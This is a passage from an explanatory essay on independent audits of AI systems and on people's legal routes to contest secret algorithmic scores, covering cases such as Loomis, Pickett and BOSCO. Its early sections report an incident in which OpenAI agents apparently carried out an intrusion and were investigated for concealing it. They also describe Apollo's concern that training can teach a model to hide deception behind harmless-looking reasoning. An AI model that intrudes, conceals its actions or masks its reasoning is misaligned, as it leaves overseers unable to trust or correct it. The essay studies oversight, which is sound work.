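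On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models had taken part, what instructions they had received and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI had asked for the question on whether the test's design contributed to the behaviour. The investigators were not to examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although related activity had begun earlier and continued afterwards.

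OpenAI planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in their data, for a total of six days. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check for gaps, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the transcript each had come from. This is a good test when the audited party supplies the records, though it can't reveal messages missing from the collection they sampled.

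In July, METR had set out what outside investigators would need for a thorough inquiry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares those needs with what the team got.

| What METR said investigators would need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI said was also closed to its own researchers |
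| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Transcripts that covered most of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because the causes in training were out of scope |
| Possibly weeks or months | Six days on site |

Without the main model, the investigators could not change one instruction and see whether the model behaved differently. They could read the agents' written explanations of their reasons but could not test them by experiment.

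METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. AI agents did much of the analysis, mostly using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. METR acknowledges that these agents had worse judgement than human researchers and produced work that was hard to check.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. For example, it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, while the private version had over a hundred. The investigators state at the start of the report that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust the investigators on this, but are better off than readers of a report with unexplained gaps.

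Critics said the team was too small and the questions too narrow. Some objected that a report should not be called independent if the company it concerns can edit it and decide whether to invite the investigators back. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Michael Chen, an adviser on AI science in California's emergency services office, called for a "third-party deep dive" into how the misbehaviour arose.

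The investigators think the exercise set an excellent precedent, and they praise OpenAI for sharing more data when asked and for bringing them in while its own inquiry was still under way. But they admit they knew a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their candour is commendable, but what they admit supports the critics' point about dependence.

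The report is good evidence of what the agents did during the days it covers, but it can't show that OpenAI has fixed the cause, because the investigators agreed not to look into that.

### AVERI's levels and the question of who pays

*Frontier AI Auditing*, AVERI's founding framework, defines four assurance levels that can be used to compare such terms. At the first level, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. The second requires more access and relies less on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommended the first as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The higher levels move towards continuous checking, and only the fourth is meant to withstand deception by the company. The METR investigation, with its short visits and company-supplied data, was much closer to the first level than to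 the fourth.

Under the terms of AVERI's sealed test of Google's Gemini model in 2026, only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers, and it then gave Google a confidential report. Google may therefore know more about its model's weaknesses, but the public doesn't know how the model performed.

AVERI says it received no compensation for the test. Its policy is to refuse money from leading AI companies and their executives but, like METR, it accepts free use of models from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Free use is probably less of a temptation than cash because an auditor can't pay salaries with it. But an auditor who could not afford to test a model without it still depends on the company.

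A ban on result-based pay, as in Illinois, doesn't remove this dependence either, because the company still chooses its auditor and can choose a different one next year. MINT Research reports that AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, has suggested that the industry could pay into a common fund, or that "auditees can pay but not select". In the benefit case, every vendor of scoring models could pay a fee to the regulator, which would then assign the auditors. The housing vendor could not drop an auditor for writing a critical report, though the regulator would need enough expertise to choose good auditors.

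### Evaluators inside the company

Some proposals would place outsiders inside AI companies for longer. Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that outside assessors should examine how a company trains a model as well as the finished model. A model might begin to deceive its developers partway through training, and later training might teach it to hide this tendency without removing it. Tests of the finished model could then miss the problem.

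Apollo wants assessors to see three kinds of evidence: intermediate versions of the model, the training data and records, and the company's decisions during training. Those decisions matter because a series of reasonable corrections can add up to a bad result. For example, staff might respond to worrying passages in a model's written reasoning by training it on more acceptable examples. If they do this often enough, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour. An auditor who sees only the final model would not know how many times this had happened.

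According to Apollo, such an assessment could run alongside training without delaying a release. Outsiders who work with several companies could also develop expertise that no single company has much reason to build. Apollo has a stake in the idea because it plans to carry out these assessments itself. Companies legitimately worry that showing outsiders large amounts of a model's reasoning could reveal how they train it. Apollo suggests keeping the material on machines that the developer controls.

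Working closely with a company for months also makes it harder for an evaluator to stay independent. She may come to see problems as the staff do, and she needs their goodwill to get information. The company can cite her presence as reassurance while a confidentiality agreement keeps her from publishing her findings. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, which mentions embedding among several current proposals, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

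The Transparency Coalition hopes that AI auditors will be careful because their reputation is at risk, as a financial auditor's is when it signs off a company's accounts. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. But Andersen had staff permanently based in Enron's offices and earned large consulting fees from it. The threat to Andersen's reputation did not prevent the fraud, and Enron's investors had already lost their money by the time Andersen collapsed.

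Embedding an evaluator is easier to defend if someone other than the company appoints and pays her. Her contract should also let her say publicly if the company refuses a request or ends her access. Otherwise the company could shut her out without anyone outside noticing.

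## Courts, trade secrets and the right to contest a decision

Auditors and regulators mostly look for faults that affect many people, but the claimant wants to know whether the benefit office got her own case wrong. If a regulator finds that the model overstates the risk for 2% of claims, she still doesn't know whether hers is one of them.

To contest her score of 0.74, she needs the details the office used, the rule it applied, a way to check that the rule gives that score, and someone with the power to overturn the decision. Her payslips showed that her recorded income was wrong, but only a rerun of the vendor's model showed that the error had changed the decision. If the vendor claims its model is a trade secret, a court may have to decide whether to allow the rerun.

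### A secret score at sentencing

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk of reoffending. Citing these scores among other reasons, the judge refused probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

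Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and couldn't check the score because COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, kept its method secret. He relied on Gardner v. Florida (1977), in which the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence based partly on information that the defence had not seen. He also objected that the score described a group of similar offenders instead of him and that it took gender into account.

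The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices pointed out that he had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often the police had arrested him. He could have corrected any wrong answers and argued that the score was too high. The sentencing judge had also given other reasons for the sentence and said it would have been the same without COMPAS.

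However, the court barred judges from using such scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. Any report containing COMPAS scores must warn the judge that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, that some studies suggest they may overstate the risk for minority offenders, and that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin's population. It must also explain that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing, which its developer has acknowledged, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

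These warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they don't show whether a particular score is too high or too low. Loomis could dispute the number of arrests on the list but couldn't find out how much each arrest had added to his score, or whether the program had calculated the score correctly.

The court's reasoning about gender is even less convincing. Loomis said COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. Neither side could prove its claim because the method was secret. The court nevertheless concluded that using gender made the scores more accurate, which is hard to judge without knowing how the program used gender.

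Loomis appealed to the US Supreme Court, which asked the federal government for its opinion (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*). The Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district evaluated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. The district rated teachers who scored below −2 as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15% of them.

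A small error could therefore move a teacher across the cut-off. Suppose a teacher's students gained 2.9 points less than average, with a standard error of 1.4. Her result would be −2.07, and the district would want her to leave. If the true gap were 2.7 points, her result would be −1.93, above the cut-off.

The teachers' union and several teachers sued the district. They asked for an order to stop it from using the scores to end teachers' contracts, not for SAS's code or for money. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that they had a strong case on due process. The US Constitution guarantees a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's property, and many of the teachers had a legally protected property interest in keeping their jobs. A fair procedure had to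 give them enough detail to show any error in the reasons for dismissal.

The district had admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores and that it never checked the scores itself. An expert working for the teachers had also failed to reproduce them, despite seeing far more of the program than any teacher could. The district had told teachers that it could not correct one score alone, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and the rerun might change everyone else's results. A teacher would therefore have needed data about other teachers' students to check her own score.

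The judge compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after failing drug tests. A laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, and an appeals court ruled that they should have had the chance to get the samples tested independently. But the judge did not order SAS to reveal anything. If a public body makes important decisions with a secret algorithm that people can't check, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy without disclosing the trade secrets.

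The judge defined accuracy narrowly, as whether SAS had followed its own method correctly with the right data. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the method was a good way to measure teaching, because the Constitution requires only that a policy have some rational connection to its purpose. Even a crude measure can meet that standard.

The ruling allowed the due-process claim to go to trial, but the two sides settled in October 2017. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge. Education Week (2017) reported that unions had filed more than a dozen such lawsuits nationwide around the same time.

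### A defence expert gets the code

In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had taken. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to the mask. Prosecutors sent the company Cybergenetics the samples that were too small or too mixed for this method, and its program, TrueAllele, also linked him to the revolver.

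New Jersey courts had never used TrueAllele, so the trial judge had to decide whether experts in the relevant fields generally accepted it as reliable. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code, test records, bug reports and lists of changes. Cybergenetics offered to let their expert read the code under supervision and take notes by hand, if he accepted an automatic penalty of $1 million for any breach of confidentiality. The company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that a person could read about ten lines an hour. At that rate, reading the program's 170,000 lines would take about eight and a half years of full-time work.

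The trial judge refused the request, but the appeals court reversed that decision in the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). It ruled that defendants can see the code of a new DNA program if they show a "particularized need" for it. Judges should consider four things:

- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert;
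- how specific the request is;
- how the court can protect the company's secrets;
- anything else particular to the case.

Prosecutors had cited 36 validation studies, but only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had co-written six of those. None had checked whether the code correctly carried out the published method. The judges also noted that a DNA likelihood ratio has no known true value to check it against, unlike a breath test, which can be compared with a blood sample. Faults found in other DNA programs also influenced them. In STRmix (2021), the maker of one of those programs replied that some of the briefs supporting Pickett had described its history incorrectly.

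Eighteen other courts had refused to order disclosure of TrueAllele's code. Those rulings did not persuade the New Jersey judges, because many relied on a Pennsylvania ruling from 2012, when only two validation studies existed, both involving Perlin. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, partly because its decision conflicted with so many others.

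### Later rulings in New Jersey and Maryland

The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) extended the right to information to facial recognition. Police had used such software to identify Arteaga, and his lawyer wanted to know its name, error rates and source code, who had run the search, and whether that person had altered the photographs. The trial judge refused the request in May 2022, and the appeals court reversed him 13 months later. According to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024), a judge had ordered Arteaga held in jail until his trial, so even a successful appeal meant a long wait.

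New Jersey's Supreme Court has since narrowed this right. In *State v. Miles*, it ruled unanimously that police must disclose their use of facial recognition, but defendants are not entitled to proprietary information such as the source code, according to Biometric Update's *NJ Supreme Court upholds police FRT disclosure requirement*. Justice Fasciale, who wrote the *Pickett* ruling as an appeals judge, thought the appeals court went too far in its reading of *Arteaga*.

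The two cases differ in how the authorities used the software. Pickett's prosecutors wanted to present TrueAllele's result at trial as evidence of guilt. According to the defence's *Respondent's Supplemental Brief*, the software in Miles's case led police to a photograph, which an informant then identified. Three more people identified Miles in a video. NJSACOP, an association of police chiefs, had argued that defendants should get source code only if prosecutors want to use the software at trial and the defence shows a particular need.

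Even with that limit, a false match can lead police to show a witness a photograph of an innocent lookalike. A defence lawyer assessing this risk would probably learn more from the software's error rate, the quality of the original picture and the other possible matches than from the code.

Courts elsewhere still accept TrueAllele. According to a Cybergenetics press release, a Maryland appeals court upheld the use of its results in a murder case in 2024, and the state's highest court declined to review the decision in January 2025.

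### What each American test would mean for the claimant

These rulings suggest different ways to decide the benefit case, though none would bind a court elsewhere. American benefit claimants start from a fairly strong position, because the US Supreme Court ruled in Goldberg v. Kelly (1970) that the state must give people a hearing before it stops their welfare payments.

| Ruling | What the court asked | Effect on the claimant's case |
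|---|---|---|
| Loomis | Could he check the inputs, and were there other reasons for the decision? | She might win, because the investigator's only recorded reason was "high score" |
| Houston | Could the teachers check that their scores were correct? | The office would have to let her check the 0.74 or stop withholding payments because of such scores |
| Pickett | Did the defence show a specific need for the code, and could a court order protect it? | Her expert could examine the model if she explained what this might reveal |

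The Houston approach would suit the claimant best, because she would not have to hire an expert. It also gives the office a reason to demand more openness from its vendor, since otherwise it can't use the scores it paid for. But an office could respond by having investigators write down another reason for every stopped payment, then argue that the score had not determined the outcome.

### A right to an explanation in the European Union

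EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions about them. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had assessed her, but Dun & Bradstreet objected that this would reveal trade secrets. A court in Vienna asked the EU Court of Justice how much Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

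In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain, in a concise and understandable way, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough, because few people could understand it. The judges suggested that telling someone how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. In the benefit case, the office could tell the claimant that her true income of 1,600 would have given her a score of 0.66, which would be more useful to her than the source code.

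If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also ruled that a country can't have a law like Austria's, which normally denied people access when trade secrets were involved.

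This review matters because, as Le Merrer and Trédan proved, a person who receives a single explanation from a remote system can't check it alone. The authority or court could ask an expert to rerun the model and compare the result with what the company said.

The right covers only fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if another organisation relies heavily on the score. The claimant could therefore argue that the score decided her case, since the investigator stopped her payment six days before opening her file. The argument would be weaker if the investigator had read the file first.

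If enough claimants pool their exact explanations, they can work out a simple formula, just as they can with exact scores. The office could reduce this risk by rounding the scores, as long as claimants could still tell whether a claim would have stayed below 0.7.

### Public code for a public rule

Spain's government uses a program called BOSCO to decide who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, reported that the program was rejecting eligible applicants. In 2018, Civio asked the ministry responsible for the program's technical specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council granted the request except for the code, and two courts agreed that the government could keep the code secret to protect its intellectual property and the security of its systems.

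In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court overruled them and ordered the government to give Civio access to the code. It held that intellectual property does not automatically outweigh the public's right to information, especially when a program decides whether people receive a social benefit. It also held that the security risk did not justify a complete refusal, and thought that openness might improve security because outsiders could find weaknesses.

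Civio had not applied for the discount, but it relied on the right to public information, so it didn't need to show that the program had treated a particular person wrongly. Civio was also likely to find its answers in the code, because BOSCO, unlike the benefit office's model, applies eligibility rules set out in law and has no learned weights. A reader can compare each rule with the legal text.

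The same approach may fail if a private company owns the program. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* explains that the US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and covers only records that a government agency controls, which often excludes licensed software. Researchers found 157 uses of AI in US federal agencies, and nearly half came from commercial vendors or partnerships with private companies.

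### When secrecy counts against a manufacturer

The EU's new Product Liability Directive instead discourages secrecy. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation without showing that the manufacturer was careless, but they normally have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

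Suppose a patient falls ill after the software in her insulin pump gives her too much insulin. Under Article 9, she must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as hospital readings and the pump's display history. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential and require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form. The manufacturer can also ask for relevant evidence from her.

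Under Article 10, the court must presume that the pump was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered. The court must presume the same if the patient shows that the pump did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any damage of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

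Even full disclosure may not be enough to prove how a complicated model went wrong. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that the product was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused her illness. The court must then presume whichever point she could not fully prove. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with logs showing that the pump delivered the right dose.

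The directive would probably not help the benefit claimant. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses such as a month without rent money. Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim either.

### Whether vendors need a privilege

Many American states let the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it in court, unless this would conceal fraud or cause injustice. The law professor Rebecca Wexler argues that this privilege has no place in criminal cases. Rowe and Prior (2022), in *Procuring Algorithmic Transparency*, quote her as saying that owners of trade secrets "should wield no special power" to keep evidence from defendants altogether. Trade-secret law exists mainly to stop competitors from taking a company's ideas, and few defendants want to compete with a maker of DNA software. Without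 the privilege, a judge could still order the defence to keep the code confidential.

Perlin argues that source code should stay secret because rivals can easily copy it, and he told the New Jersey court that at least ten other groups had developed similar software. Experts who also work for one of those groups are a reasonable concern, and both sides' proposed orders in the Pickett case excluded them. New Jersey's Attorney General opposed the request but conceded that disclosure would not harm the state's case. According to Forensic Magazine, TrueAllele's main competitor, STRmix, has never claimed trade-secret protection in court, which suggests that a company can sell DNA software without it.

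Perlin also argues that testing a program reveals more than reading its code, just as people learn about a car by driving it rather than studying its blueprints. Prosecutors cited work in which STRmix's developers tested New York's DNA program and found its data-discarding function. But the developers called this a rediscovery, and the defence expert who first found the function had read the code. Testing did expose several faults in STRmix, so a defendant may need both testing and the code. Perlin's argument also addresses only how useful the code would be, not whether disclosing it would harm the company.

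Owners of other systems worry that people will game them. This worry makes no sense for DNA software, because suspects can't change the DNA they left at a crime scene. It makes more sense for the benefit office, but claimants can't easily change some inputs, such as address history, and the office can check reported incomes against tax records.

In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that courts and regulators should treat claims about gaming and trade secrets as open to challenge, because organisations may also use secrecy to hide poor decisions. They suggest disclosing different things to different people, for example by publishing error rates but showing code only to regulators. They would presume that more disclosure is needed if a system is less accurate for some social groups, or if one kind of error is much more common than the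 other. This seems sensible, but someone independent must first measure the error rates. The benefit office, for instance, doesn't know how many frauds its model misses.

### Protective orders, closed review and neutral experts

A protective order is a court order that lets named people examine secret material under set conditions. In the Pickett case, both sides accepted the idea of one but could not agree on financial liability or how the inspection would work. The appeals court noted that a model order used by a federal court in California, which handles some of the world's most valuable patent disputes, includes no automatic financial penalty. Courts can already punish people who break their orders.

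The conditions of an inspection determine whether it is useful. Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, wanted to run the program as well as read it, copy short passages into his report, and consult specialists in biology and statistics. An expert limited to handwritten notes could do none of this properly. Pickett's lawyers proposed putting the code on a separate computer supplied by the company, which would make a leak less likely and still allow a proper examination.

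Even a well-drafted order is of little use to someone who can't pay an expert. That expense may be manageable in a murder case with a public defender, but only a month's rent is at stake for the benefit claimant. An appeals body that could require a rerun would be much more practical for her.

In a closed review, the judge or regulator examines the secret material without showing it to the other side. The EU procedure for disputed trade secrets can work this way. It is cheaper than a protective order and exposes the secret to fewer people. But the person affected can't point out mistakes in evidence she hasn't seen. For example, the claimant knew her income was 1,600, but a judge alone with the file might have had no reason to doubt the figure of 1,900. The judge should at least show her everything the office recorded about her, since none of it is the vendor's secret.

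A court can also appoint a neutral expert. One examination can serve everyone affected by the same system, which saves money and exposes the secret only once. In 2008, New Jersey's Supreme Court reported that an independent review had found significant errors in a breath-testing device's code, which the manufacturer had to disclose. However, a neutral expert might answer only the questions the court asks. In the Pickett case, the New Jersey Appellate Division thought that someone working for the defence should examine the code. A defence expert has more reason to keep looking after the first few tests succeed.

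### Settling access before the city signs

Rowe and Prior think public bodies should negotiate access when they buy a system, before anyone has a decision to contest. Their main example is Michael Williams, whom Chicago prosecutors charged with murder in a case that relied heavily on ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunshots. The software first classified the sound as a firecracker, with 98% confidence, and placed it about a mile from where prosecutors said the shooting took place. The company's analysts changed both findings by hand.

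Williams's lawyers asked for the company's secret procedures and the names of the analysts. The company refused to give the names, and prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence instead of answering the defence's motion. They later dropped the case, but by then Williams had spent 11 months in jail. Chicago had a three-year, $33 million contract with the company, so it was in a good position to insist on better terms. Besides the source code, Williams needed a record of who had changed the findings and why.

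Houston's school district had similar trouble because it had licensed a program that it couldn't inspect itself. A better contract for the benefit office might require the vendor to:

- keep every version of the model for as long as claimants can appeal;
- rerun disputed claims for an appeals body, or let it run the model itself;
- accept a standard protective order if a court allows an expert to examine the model;
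- agree that inputs, error rates and records of manual changes are not trade secrets.

Rowe and Prior favour settling these terms contract by contract, because vendors' secrets differ in value and some decisions affect people more seriously than others. Police have a reason to negotiate, since a court may exclude evidence from a program the defence can't examine. The Knight Institute suggests governments consider a vendor's openness alongside its price. But a small town may have little influence over a large vendor, and a city that signed years ago may have to wait until the contract ends.

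A state can avoid these problems by passing a law that applies to every vendor. In 2019, Idaho removed trade-secret protection from the tools its courts use to assess defendants before trial, and required the tools to be open to the public. A city can't change trade-secret law, but it can write the claimant's right to a rerun into its own appeal rules as well as the vendor's contract. Including it in the appeal rules would help the claimant because she isn't a party to the contract and might be unable to enforce it.
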